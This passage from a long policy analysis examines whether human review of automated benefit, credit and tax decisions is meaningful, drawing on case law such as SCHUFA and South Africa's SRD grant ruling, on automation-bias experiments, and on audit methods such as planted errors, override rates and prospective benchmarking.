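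Butler sees a close parallel with software. The rule is satisfied as long as an officer has the last word, even if the officer lacks the time, expertise or evidence to question the recommendation. The rule is also too strict on fully automated decisions, which it makes legally doubtful even if the responsible official carefully chose how the system works.

One of his examples shows how little it can help to have a human make the final decision. After a 2014 television investigation into cheating in an English test for student visas, the Home Office asked the test provider, ETS, to identify who had cheated. ETS used a voice-recognition algorithm that flagged 97% of 58,000 results as fraudulent, and the Home Office relied on these findings to withdraw thousands of visas. Anyone who saw the total had good reason to doubt the algorithm, but an official looking at one flagged student would have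 had little evidence against it.

Butler wants accountable senior officials to keep control of the important design choices. No minister can review thousands of decisions a day, but a senior official can make the few design choices that shape them. Suppose the benefits office's supplier offers two settings, each with six errors a day. One produces two wrong refusals and four wrong grants, and the other produces five wrong refusals and one wrong grant. Choosing between them means deciding whether to put claimants' homes or public money at greater risk, and at present an engineer at the supplier might make that choice without telling anyone.

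Butler finds some support in *Noon v Matthews*, a case about illegal punt operators on the River Cam. The High Court held that the river's Conservators had to set the policy on prosecutions themselves but could let their river manager decide individual cases. It rejected the suggestion that they should leave the preparation to the manager and keep only the final approval. Butler finds no such reasoning in the higher courts, which tend to treat a power as either wholly delegable or not delegable at all. He doubts that judges will change this on their own and thinks Parliament may have to specify which design choices officials must keep.

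This would help with the accountability gap, because a named official would answer for the setting that produced five wrong refusals a day. It would not get the woman a hearing, so it works better alongside the safeguards than in place of them.

### When the score is the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) protected people without examining what the last person in the process did. The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for her data. It gave her the score and a rough account of the method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also told her that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

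The CJEU read "decision" in Article 22 of the GDPR broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling. As for the score's effects, the German court that referred the case had found that a bank refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The CJEU concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so whatever the bank's employee did came after that decision.

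The judges worried that people would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its method to OQ because it had decided nothing. The bank might have to explain it but couldn't, since a lender generally doesn't know how the agency arrived at a score. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, as the 2018 guidance had, so SCHUFA's scoring was allowed only if one of the article's exceptions applied.

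The benefits authority runs its own software and signs the letters, so it could not send the woman to another organisation for an explanation. The court's worry about a gap between two organisations applies less strongly here, though Austria's supreme administrative court has asked whether a score was decisive within a single agency.

Someone still has to establish how strongly the later decision draws on the score. The CJEU relied on the German court's description for this, as a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. In the benefits office, a high rate of agreement would not show this, because a careful officer also confirms most recommendations from software that is usually right.

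A test based on influence may therefore cover careful offices as well as careless ones. That is a serious defect under a prohibition, because a careful office would need a statute to authorise work it was already doing well. Under a rule like Article 22C, the office would only have to tell refused claimants about the software and review the cases of those who asked. So people who want to extend protection to assisted decisions have a good reason to accept the British preference for safeguards over bans.

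### More than 100 tax selection tools

In public administration, scores often determine whom officials will examine. In a letter to the Dutch state secretary for taxation on 8 August 2025, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, the data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) asked the tax administration to plan how it would test its more than 100 automated selection tools against Article 22 and the rules on discrimination.

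Selection for a check can do harm by itself, even though a tool that picks tax returns for checking does not set anyone's tax and the inspector may find nothing wrong. Under the Dutch childcare benefit model, officials could hold back a family's payment while they checked the file. The authority therefore wants meaningful human intervention before selection has significant consequences, and it wants no other significant consequences to follow automatically.

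The administration's answers had worried the authority. For more than half of the tools, the administration had based the selection criteria on general experience or had not documented the reasons for them. It did not seem to check regularly for discrimination. In some cases no human intervened, or the administration did not know whether anyone did. An organisation that does not know whether a human took part cannot reliably apply a rule that depends on it, but it could find out what happens to people after a tool selects them.

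The authority accepts that prior human intervention may be unnecessary if the final decision has no legal or other significant effect. It asked for the plan by 1 December 2025 and wanted the administration to consider whether its risk selection needed a specific law.

### A presumption of automation

In its 2025 paper, the EDPS proposed a "presumption of automation by default" where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. An organisation using such a system would treat it as if it operated autonomously and apply effective oversight to it. One of the paper's examples is HART, a tool that Durham police introduced in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers still decided between custody and rehabilitation but frequently followed the score. Under the presumption, the force would have had to supervise HART as though its score decided the outcome.

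But the suspects would have gained no new rights. The presumption leads only to better oversight, and the organisation itself would judge whether its staff rely heavily on the system. A legislature could make the presumption much stronger by treating a decision as automated unless the authority proves that a person really made it. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal put Uber in roughly that position. The benefits authority has only a log of clicks, so it would probably fail to rebut the presumption, and the woman would then get the Article 22C safeguards without having to prove anything about the officer.

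The wording of Article 22 could still change. The European Commission proposed to rewrite it as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and to let companies use the exception for contracts even where a person could have made the decision. That exception would rarely help a benefits authority, because it acts under statute. EDRi noted that the member states' first compromise draft left the change out. The text that the CJEU interpreted in SCHUFA applies until the EU settles the reform.

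### A person who comes in afterwards

Safeguards after the decision still depend on a human reviewer, who has to read the woman's representations, intervene when she asks and rule on her challenge. Article 22C does not define the reviewer's duties either, or require the intervention to be "meaningful". The Act does require "meaningful human involvement" when the police reconsider certain automated decisions, and a court might well read the same requirement into Article 22C. But on the wording alone, an authority could argue that an officer who reopens the woman's file and clicks "confirm" again has intervened.

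South Africa has had a very large-scale dispute about this kind of later review. Its Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced in May 2020, pays 370 rand (about $23) a month to adults with almost no means. About 8 million people receive it (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). Software checks applicants against bank records and government databases. Under the regulations of April 2022, the bank result prevailed if it conflicted with the databases.

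The bank check shows how much money an applicant received in a month but not why. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, notes that a deposit could be a temporary loan or money received for someone else. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, but the bank check was not the only possible cause, because the new regulations also lowered the income limit and restricted applications to the internet.

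In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), a think tank and a campaign group challenged the regulations in the High Court of South Africa. The National Treasury defended the bank check partly by arguing that wrongly excluded people could appeal. They had 90 days to appeal online to an independent tribunal, but the regulations barred them from submitting any evidence they had not provided with the original application.

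Suppose an applicant's cousin lends her 1,000 rand for a funeral, and the bank check counts it as income above the 624 rand limit. She had no reason to mention the loan when she applied. After the refusal she could ask her cousin for a letter, but the tribunal could not accept it. The tribunal member might be independent, conscientious and authorised to overturn the refusal, but would still have no more information than the software had.

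The government's lawyers conceded in court that the appeal did not allow further evidence. Judge Twala considered the appeal too narrow and thought it should become "a complete rehearing" with a new decision on the merits. Fasken's *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025) reports that the judgment required the government to let unsuccessful applicants present new evidence. Gaffley reports that the court also invalidated the regulations authorising the automated bank and database checks.

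The judge did not hold that a human must decide every application. He accepted that the state needs safeguards against fraud and error when paying out public money, provided they are reasonable and fair. The decision also depended on the constitutional right to social assistance, which many countries lack.

The government appealed. According to Damons, the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not given judgment by 25 November. The findings on automated vetting may therefore be overturned. The weakness of the appeal procedure is less open to doubt, because the government admitted it and told the court that it did not oppose a wider procedure.

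### Duties for the second look

The benefits authority could learn from this and write duties for the officer who reviews a refusal on request:

A different officer takes the case, reads the original file and accepts any new evidence. That officer decides the claim again, without assuming the refusal was right, and replies within ten working days. In the reply, the officer names the condition the claimant does not meet and responds to what she sent. If the officer reverses the refusal, the authority pays the arrears at once and reports the error to whoever manages the software.

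If ten of the day's 40 refused claimants ask for a review and each case takes twenty minutes, the reviews take 200 minutes, a little under half of one officer's day. The authority would then have time to reconsider each of these cases seriously, and the officer could use the claimant's request to decide where to start.

But the review helps only people who ask for it. If two of the 40 refusals are wrong and one of those claimants never replies, even a perfect reviewer will correct only one mistake. People who are ill, who struggle with official letters or who have no internet access are probably the least likely to ask. Review on request also leaves wrongly granted claims uncorrected.

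It can even give the authority less reason to check claims beforehand. At the reading times used earlier, an officer needs 210 minutes to read the day's 40 refusals before they go out. If the officer catches the two wrong ones, the office avoids at most two later reviews, or 40 minutes of work. The authority would therefore use less staff time by letting the software refuse all 40 people and waiting to see who objects.

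## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

A reviewer has to be able to notice the software's mistakes, whether the review comes before or after a refusal. The first two views assume that an officer with enough time, information and authority will usually do so. Green doubts this, so he wants authorities to test their reviewers before relying on them.

Researchers have measured two easily confused things: whether people decide better with software than without it, and whether they catch the software's mistakes. An officer who gets 8% of claims wrong unaided, and then starts copying software that gets 5% wrong, improves by three percentage points without catching any of the software's mistakes.

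### Lay people with a risk score

Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested members of the public in March 2019, recruiting them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In one task, 1,156 participants predicted whether criminal defendants, if released, would commit another offence or miss their trial. In another, 732 predicted whether borrowers would default. Each participant read 40 short profiles of real people and estimated each person's risk from 0 to 100%.

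The researchers scored each prediction as 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it did not. A 50% risk prediction for a borrower who repaid scored 0.75, while a 0% prediction would have scored 1. For defendants, participants averaged 0.750 without the software's risk score and 0.774 with it. The risk score helped them, but they still did worse than the software alone, which averaged about 0.80.

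Participants could not tell when the software was performing badly. The researchers tried five ways of presenting the risk score in each task, and only one of the ten combinations showed people relying on it more when it was more accurate. Reliance also differed by the defendant's race. When the software rated a defendant as riskier than people did unaided, participants who saw the plain score gave it as much weight as their own judgment if the defendant was black, but only 12% of the weight if the defendant was white.

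When participants recorded a prediction before seeing the software's and could then revise it, their average rose to 0.782 and the racial gap in the software's influence shrank by 81.5%, but they still did worse than the software alone. Explaining the risk score did not improve accuracy, and telling participants how each case had turned out reduced it. After learning the first outcome, many of them began to predict 0% or 100%.

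However, the participants had almost nothing they could use to catch a mistake, because the defendants' profiles contained only the five facts that the software used, plus race and gender. The benefits officer, in contrast, has a payslip that the software may have misread. The experiment is good evidence that lay people can't spot a bad prediction by rereading its inputs, but weaker evidence about an officer who can look up the answer.

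Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe an experiment from autumn 2021 in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. In it, 292 students at the technical university ETH used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. They could take advice from a statistical model or from a human, and the researchers chose human estimates that closely matched the model's. When students had to accept the advice unchanged, 66% preferred the model. Letting them adjust it raised that share by seven percentage points.

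The students' adjustments made the final estimates less accurate, although the loss of accuracy after advice from the model was not statistically significant. More worryingly, students were less likely to adjust advice with a large error than advice with a small one, which is the opposite of what a safeguard against serious errors should do. They had only a short profile, so they may have had few clues that an estimate was badly wrong. Still, the result supports Green's concern that human review makes people more comfortable with software without making it safer.

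### Professionals and biased advice

For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Most of the researchers were from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Each professional made twelve choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much borrowed money to return. A professional's pay depended on how well one of the chosen applicants had performed.

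About a third of the professionals chose unaided. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the last two groups which model they had, but this made no difference to how readily they followed it. The professionals who chose unaided favoured women. Those with the fair model did not show that preference, and those with the generic model discriminated against women and Italians.

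Yet even when the software gave one applicant a clearly better overall grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the software. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice. Reviewers can therefore override software often and still adopt its bias.

EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concludes from this study that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. That conclusion is fair, but the pay scheme rewarded participants for picking applicants who performed well, not for treating applicants fairly. The 13 professionals interviewed afterwards put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for more guidance on when to override. The second view's argument about undefined roles explains this result at least as well as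 Green's doubts do.

HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that when participants in a University of Washington study picked three of five candidates to interview, their choices mirrored the racial bias in simulated AI suggestions.

Reviewers may also accept advice selectively. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for following advice because it fits a stereotype. Their participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance alongside evidence that contradicted it. Participants did not defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. But in a second experiment, participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. When the researchers repeated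 the design with Dutch civil servants, shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, they found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. They suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, in which case the improvement might not last.

*'Just like I thought'*, an experiment with a mock predictive policing system, found that Dutch police officers tended to follow recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgment. Explanations had no effect on their trust. Relying on intuition helps when the officer is right and the software is wrong. But a benefits officer who already suspects self-employed people of hiding income would probably accept the software's wrong refusal of a self-employed claimant.

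### Whether training makes a difference

Trained people seem to resist bad advice better than lay people, at least in work they know. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Most of the nine used Mechanical Turk workers or gave experts a task unlike their own job. Where experts did familiar work, automation bias was much weaker or absent. Thirteen studies is a small sample. The survey's explanation is that people paid by the task have little reason to check carefully, which is plausible but only a guess.

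*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Training may not explain the whole gap, because the cadets also differ from the public in age and were selected by the academy. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice, and the cadets' training did not seem to eliminate this tendency.

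Experienced reviewers don't always catch errors either. Green points out that judges across the United States regularly depart from algorithmic advice, usually for the worse, although they have to predict what a defendant will do, which is harder than finding a payslip.

### The faulty score in Allegheny County

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports strong field evidence in favour of human review, which a software fault made possible. Allegheny County, in Pennsylvania, runs a telephone hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and call workers decide which reports the county should investigate. From August 2016, most reports came with a score from 1 to 20 that reflected how likely the county was to remove a child from home or receive another report about the child. If the risk of removal was high enough, the software labelled an investigation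 "mandatory", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

For a time, the software miscalculated some of the scores, partly because its database queries wrongly returned zeros. The researchers later worked out the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions, using data on 11,802 reports.

The call workers paid attention to the software. After it was introduced, they investigated 71% of the reports that deserved a mandatory label, up from 58%. But they followed it less when it was wrong. Among reports that displayed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. Their suspicions were often right. When social workers visited the families, they opened a case in more than half of the reports with scores that were too low, compared with only 15% of the others.

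Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They declined 34% of the investigations that the software labelled mandatory, and 43% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. The other 57% of the investigations labelled by mistake still went ahead, though some of those families may have needed one for reasons the score did not cover.

The study is more relevant to public administration than experiments with students because trained staff were making decisions about real children. However, a "wrong" score here means one that the software had miscalculated, often only slightly, and a correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a child. The researchers also could not assign faulty scores at random.

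The workers may never have noticed the fault. They heard the call and could open the county's records, which still contained the history that the software had missed. A worker who barely glanced at the score and relied on those could have produced much the same pattern. The study therefore shows the value of other information more clearly than it shows any skill at detecting errors. The workers had also learned the job before the software arrived, and the researchers ask whether later recruits would do as well.

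Field data rarely separate correct scores from wrong ones. Job advisers in Poland seldom changed the profiles their software assigned, but nobody can calculate what share of the errors they caught without knowing how many profiles were wrong.

### Language models and planted errors

A language model can give fluent reasons for a recommendation and cite sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 46 doctors' answers to medical cases with and without a model's help. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with help. When a doctor had the right answer unaided and the model advised a wrong one, the doctor resisted the advice 64.6% of the time. The study was small, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 78%.

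Citations made doctors more likely to accept the model's advice, whether it was right or wrong. When the doctor was wrong and the model was right, a supporting citation raised the chance that the doctor would accept the advice from 34% to 77%. When the doctor was right and the model was wrong, a citation cut the chance that the doctor would resist the advice from 92% to 35%. If the benefits software recommends a refusal and cites "bank statement, page 3", the precise reference may make an officer feel that someone has already checked it.

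Experts who know their job is to find mistakes also miss many of them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They did not always act on their doubts. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17% of cases where it was right.

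When most recommendations are right, even a low rate of false alarms can undo the benefit of catching errors. In the invented benefits office, six of the day's 120 recommendations are wrong. At these rates, including the 10% false-alarm rate, the officer would object to about fourteen recommendations, of which fewer than three would be wrong. If the officer reversed all fourteen, claimants would receive about fifteen wrong decisions that day instead of six. If the officer instead spent ten more minutes on each of those files, the extra reading would take 140 minutes and could remove most of the false alarms. Rating a teaching video is more subjective than checking a payslip, so the officer might well do better than these experts.

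Software can also improve the checking. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for reviewing requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant does not respond to a claim. Reviewers checked whether each debt case met requirements such as a correct address for the debtor. The tool raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time by over 25%. With it, they made 48% fewer errors about the address and 62% fewer about one of the balances. The task resembles the benefits officer's work because the answers are in the documents. However, these figures do not measure how many of the tool's own mistakes the reviewers caught.

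Recent evidence from public offices also doesn't show how many of an AI tool's errors officers would stop. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) mentions a randomised trial in which a chatbot could help benefits caseworkers answer factual questions when it was accurate. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), a field experiment, found that the effect of generative AI on staff performance varied with the task. These results could help an authority decide where to use such tools.

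### Which conditions help

Independent information has the best support from field evidence. The Allegheny workers had information from the call and the county's records, and they did much better than Green and Chen's participants, who had little more than the software's own inputs. The comparison is loose because the two groups also differed in training and in what was at stake. It still suggests that an authority should give the officer the original payslip as well as the income figure the software extracted from it.

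Recording a judgment first also helped in Green and Chen's experiment, but the gain in accuracy was small and the participants were lay people. Even doctors who had a case right unaided abandoned the right answer about a third of the time when the model's answer differed from theirs, which suggests that the difficulty comes later, when the reviewer sees the software's answer. An officer who has written "qualifies" might do the same on seeing a confident refusal. The duty specification in the second view requires the officer to reread the disputed evidence at that point, which seems sensible, but these experiments did not test it.

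The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI system's errors less often if doing so took effort. If the benefits officer can confirm with one click but must fill in a form to disagree, the office is discouraging the corrections it wants. Effort does not always stop people, since the Allegheny workers declined a third of "mandatory" investigations even though they needed a supervisor's approval each time.

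There is limited evidence on how the time reviewers have affects the number of errors they catch. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks appeared to increase overreliance on software, while people relied on it less when they had to answer to others. But neither Green and Chen nor Gaudeul and colleagues varied how long participants had for each case, so their experiments don't show whether reviewers given ten minutes per claim would catch twice as many errors as those given 3.5, or hardly any more.

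Feedback does not always improve reviewers' decisions. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre study wanted to know whether their decisions had turned out well, but Green and Chen's participants made worse decisions when they were told. The effect of feedback may depend on the kind of task. A defendant with a 30% risk of reoffending may or may not reoffend, so a reviewer learns very little from a single outcome. By contrast, a payslip has a definite correct reading, and an officer who is told they missed an error knows what to look for next time. Planting errors and giving immediate feedback, as the EDPS recommends, may therefore work better in a benefits office than outcome feedback did in Green and Chen's experiment.

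### A trial that could settle the point

None of these studies tests benefits officers under a normal workload on claims with known right answers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds the same gap in research on oversight generally, where most work is conceptual or relies on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on how to assess AI in public services, also calls for tests of actual reviewer decisions.

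In the meantime, people who plan such systems have to guess how many errors reviewers will correct. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a review of payments in SNAP, the American food benefit programme, and assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the errors flagged to them. The experts who checked the teaching videos caught only 44% of the planted errors. At that rate, the SNAP reviewers would correct just over half as many errors as the paper assumes.

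A national benefits authority could run a trial instead of guessing. It would randomly assign each claim to an officer working without software, to an officer reviewing the software's recommendation, or to the software alone. Specialists who had not seen the recommendation would then determine the correct decision. The authority would send decision letters only after they had finished, so that no claimant lost a home because of the experiment. Among the reviewed claims, the authority would also vary how much time officers had for each file and whether they recorded their own decision before seeing the recommendation.

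The trial would have to be large because errors are uncommon. Measuring a catch rate of around 50% to within five percentage points takes about 385 wrong recommendations. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, officers must review about 7,700 claims to see that many. This would take one officer 64 working days at the usual 3.5 minutes per claim, or a specialist about 367 at twenty minutes per claim. Those figures cover only one set of working conditions, and they would rise if some officers were much more careful than others.

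Planting errors would take less work, because the authority would know which recommendations it had altered. It would have to plant them sparingly, since an officer who finds a mistake in every third file will start to check more carefully than one who finds six mistakes a day. The trial should also run for many months, to allow for the loss of alertness that Spatola found.

Even a trial like this needs right answers. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) questions whether anyone knows the "unbiased true outcome" in matters such as fair hiring, where people can disagree about what fairness requires. Specialists should be able to agree on whether a claimant's income is above the limit, but they may not agree on whether illness was a good enough reason for missing a deadline. If an officer and a specialist disagree about the illness, the authority cannot simply count the officer's answer as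 an error.

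## Can anyone outside check whether a review took place?

A standard for reviewers is enforceable only if a claimant, a court or a regulator can find out whether officers met it. An authority that had tested its officers would know how many errors they catch, but it might not want to disclose this. The five views depend on outside checks to different degrees. Testing each decision for meaningful involvement requires evidence about one officer and one file, which is the hardest kind to get. Green's proposal requires error rates for a whole office. Giving claimants the same safeguards whether or not a human took part avoids most of the problem, but a claimant who asks for a second look may still not know whether it took place.

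Even basic facts can take a long time to get. In the UK, campaigners spent a year sending freedom of information requests about IPIC, software that recommends actions to immigration officials. According to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, the Home Office disclosed some information after a complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office but withheld specifics, arguing that migrants would use them to "game" the system. That may be a fair reason to keep some selection rules secret, but it is a poor reason to withhold the share of recommendations that officials reject, which would hardly help anyone evade the rules.

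### Time per case

Time is probably the easiest evidence to collect, because case software can log when an officer opens a file and when the officer confirms the result. These logs can show that an officer could not have read the files, for example when the officer confirms 120 in twenty minutes, but they are weak evidence that an officer did read them. An officer who knows that the manager looks for three minutes per file can open one, do something else, and confirm the result three minutes later.

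A quick review can still be a proper one. In the study of court requests described earlier, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, reviewers with the tool were faster and more accurate. A regulator who took falling review times as a sign of rubber-stamping would have wrongly suspected these reviewers.

A regulator therefore needs to know how long a proper review takes. The Dutch data protection authority's draft guidance, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), suggests going through the process several times with reviewers, if necessary on synthetic data. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. An organisation that exceeds it must slow the system down, pause less important work or add reviewers. An inspector could check such a limit against staff rotas without having to judge how attentive the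 reviewers were.

### What a 1% override rate means

Suppose the benefits officers handle 10,000 recommendations, of which 500 are wrong, and change 100 of them.

| | Wrong recommendations | Correct recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer changed | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Officer confirmed | 440 | 9,460 | 9,900 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The override rate is 1% (100 of 10,000 recommendations), and the catch rate is 12% (60 of 500 wrong recommendations). The officers also overturned 40 correct recommendations, so claimants receive 480 wrong decisions instead of 500. At 120 claims a day, the review took about 83 working days, or more than four days for each of the 20 errors it removed on net.

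Now suppose the software makes only 100 wrong recommendations in 10,000, and careful officers catch every one. Their override rate is also 1%, but their catch rate is 100%. An outsider who sees only the number of changes cannot tell these two offices apart.

Knowing the software's error rate helps an outsider judge how many errors officers could have caught. If 500 recommendations are wrong and officers change only 100, they cannot have caught more than 20% of the errors, even if every change was right. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on software security, recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) reports the ICO's position that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that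 they genuinely assessed its outputs. The second condition protects the careful officers in the example above if they can demonstrate that they made such assessments.

A low override rate doesn't prove that officers agree with the software. Polish job advisers rarely changed the profiles their software assigned, but 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, according to an official evaluation reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same software, finds that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shape how staff oversee it.

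A target for overrides would make things worse. If the manager demanded 5%, officers could meet it by changing another 400 recommendations at random. That would fix about 18 wrong recommendations but overturn about 382 correct ones. Wrong decisions would rise from 480 to about 844, even though the override rate would look better. The Home Office told the ICO that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting IPIC's recommendations, which seems right. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also warns that a high correction rate is not necessarily desirable, and recommends reviewing individual cases alongside the figures.

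A regulator with access to the files could estimate the catch rate directly by having specialists re-decide all 100 changed claims and a random 500 of the 9,900 that officers confirmed. They would find about 22 errors among the 500, which implies about 436 missed errors among the 9,900 and a catch rate of 12%. Given sampling error, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 17%. At twenty minutes per file, the work would take one specialist about 29 working days. The EDPS suggests sampling decision logs, for example 10% of them, covering both positive and negative outcomes. This is useful as long as the auditor opens the files behind the logs.

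### Written reasons

Organisations often ask for reasons only when a reviewer disagrees with the software. Privacy International found that Home Office officials must explain why they reject an IPIC recommendation but not why they accept one. It quotes an organisation with clients affected by IPIC, which says that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons.

In the benefits office, a rule like this would produce 100 explanations, none about the 440 errors that officers confirmed. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, expects organisations to log what reviewers considered when they made their final decisions, as well as any overrides and the reasons for them.

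Reasons are most useful when an outsider can check them against the file. "Evidence considered" could appear on every refusal, but an outsider can compare "The payslip of 3 March shows weekly pay of £310" with the payslip itself, and an officer who invents such details will eventually be caught. A detailed reason is evidence of a review only if the officer, not the software, wrote it.

### A judgment recorded first

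An officer who records a decision before seeing the recommendation leaves much better evidence. For each claim, a regulator has the officer's first decision, the software's recommendation and the final decision. Ghanem suggests tracking how many decisions have such a record and how often the officer's decision differs from the software's recommendation.

The three entries can show where a review goes wrong. Suppose officers corrected only 60 of the 500 wrong recommendations, but their first decisions had been right in 300 of the 500 cases. They had read the files well enough but then deferred to the software, so the authority should look at its training and at how managers treat disagreement. If their first decisions had been right in only 70 cases, the problem arose before they saw the recommendation, and more time or better evidence might help.

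Officers can still cheat if they can work out the recommendation early, for instance because the queue puts suspected refusals at the top. A regulator should therefore test the screen as well as count the entries, and make sure nobody can edit the first decision later.

### Planted errors

Planting errors, which both the Dutch authority and the EDPS suggest, would take a regulator much less work than a specialist audit. Suppose a regulator plants 50 wrong recommendations among the office's ordinary claims and the officers catch six. The estimated catch rate is 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 24%.

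The regulator could fairly conclude from this that the officers miss most errors of the kind planted. If the authority had claimed that its officers catch half of them, the test would be strong evidence against that claim. But the regulator could not tell whether the true catch rate was 10% or 20%, and would need about 200 planted errors to narrow the range to 8% to 17%, as in the specialist audit. The regulator also could not conclude that the officer ignored the woman's payslip, because even officers with a 12% catch rate read some files carefully.

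The test also needs correct recommendations that look similar to the incorrect ones. Otherwise an officer who rejects everything suspicious gets a perfect score, and the regulator never learns how many correct recommendations that officer rejects.

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. Ghanem proposes checking this with what he calls the coincident-failure ratio, which is the reviewer's miss rate on the system's own errors divided by the miss rate on independently planted errors. In the benefits office, officers missed 440 of the software's 500 errors and 44 of the 50 planted ones. Both miss rates are 88%, so the ratio is 1, meaning the planted errors were about as hard to find as the real ones. If the regulator had planted crude errors, such as an income of zero beside a clear payslip, officers might have missed only half. The ratio would then be 0.88 ÷ 0.50, or 1.76, and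 the regulator would have estimated a catch rate of 50% when the real one was 12%.

Calculating this ratio requires some real errors, so planting errors cannot fully replace audits. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a middle course, in which the organisation replays old cases. Reviewers with enough time and resources establish the right answers, and the organisation compares these with what its staff catch under a normal workload.

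An authority that wants a good result can run the test on a quiet day, warn its staff or reuse last year's cases. Ghanem advises treating test sets as sensitive and rotating them. Letting the regulator choose the cases and the dates would be safer still. The EDPS adds that injected anomalies must not affect individuals, so someone has to stop every planted refusal before it is sent out.

### Deciding some claims without the software

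Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, proposed a different check called prospective benchmarking. When an agency adopts an AI tool, it reserves a random set of cases for staff to decide without it. One of their examples is Insight, which flags errors in draft decisions on disability benefits. The US Social Security Administration could switch Insight off for a random group of cases and compare the results with the rest.

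The random choice matters because offices that volunteer for new software may differ from those that refuse it. The same agency had compared branches that adopted another tool, which groups similar cases, with branches that did not. Fewer errors in the first group might have come from keener managers rather than the tool.

Suppose the benefits office sends 500 of the 10,000 claims to officers without the software's recommendation. Officers refuse 25% of these and 33% of the others. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap, so the software is very probably changing what officers decide. The gap alone doesn't prove automation bias, because the software may be correcting officers who are too generous. To tell which, specialists would have to establish the right decisions for the claims in both groups.

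Engstrom and Ho say the reserved cases would also show when a model had gone out of date, give the agency a standard to hold a contractor to, and keep staff in practice.

If the software helps, the main drawback is that people in the reserved group will get more wrong decisions. If officers working unaided get 8% of claims wrong, the 500 reserved claims will include 40 wrong decisions, compared with about 24 under the usual arrangement. The office could reduce this harm by running the software after the officer has decided and rechecking any disagreements before it sends the letters. Unaided work may also be slower. At eight minutes per claim instead of 3.5, the reserved group would take about five extra working days.

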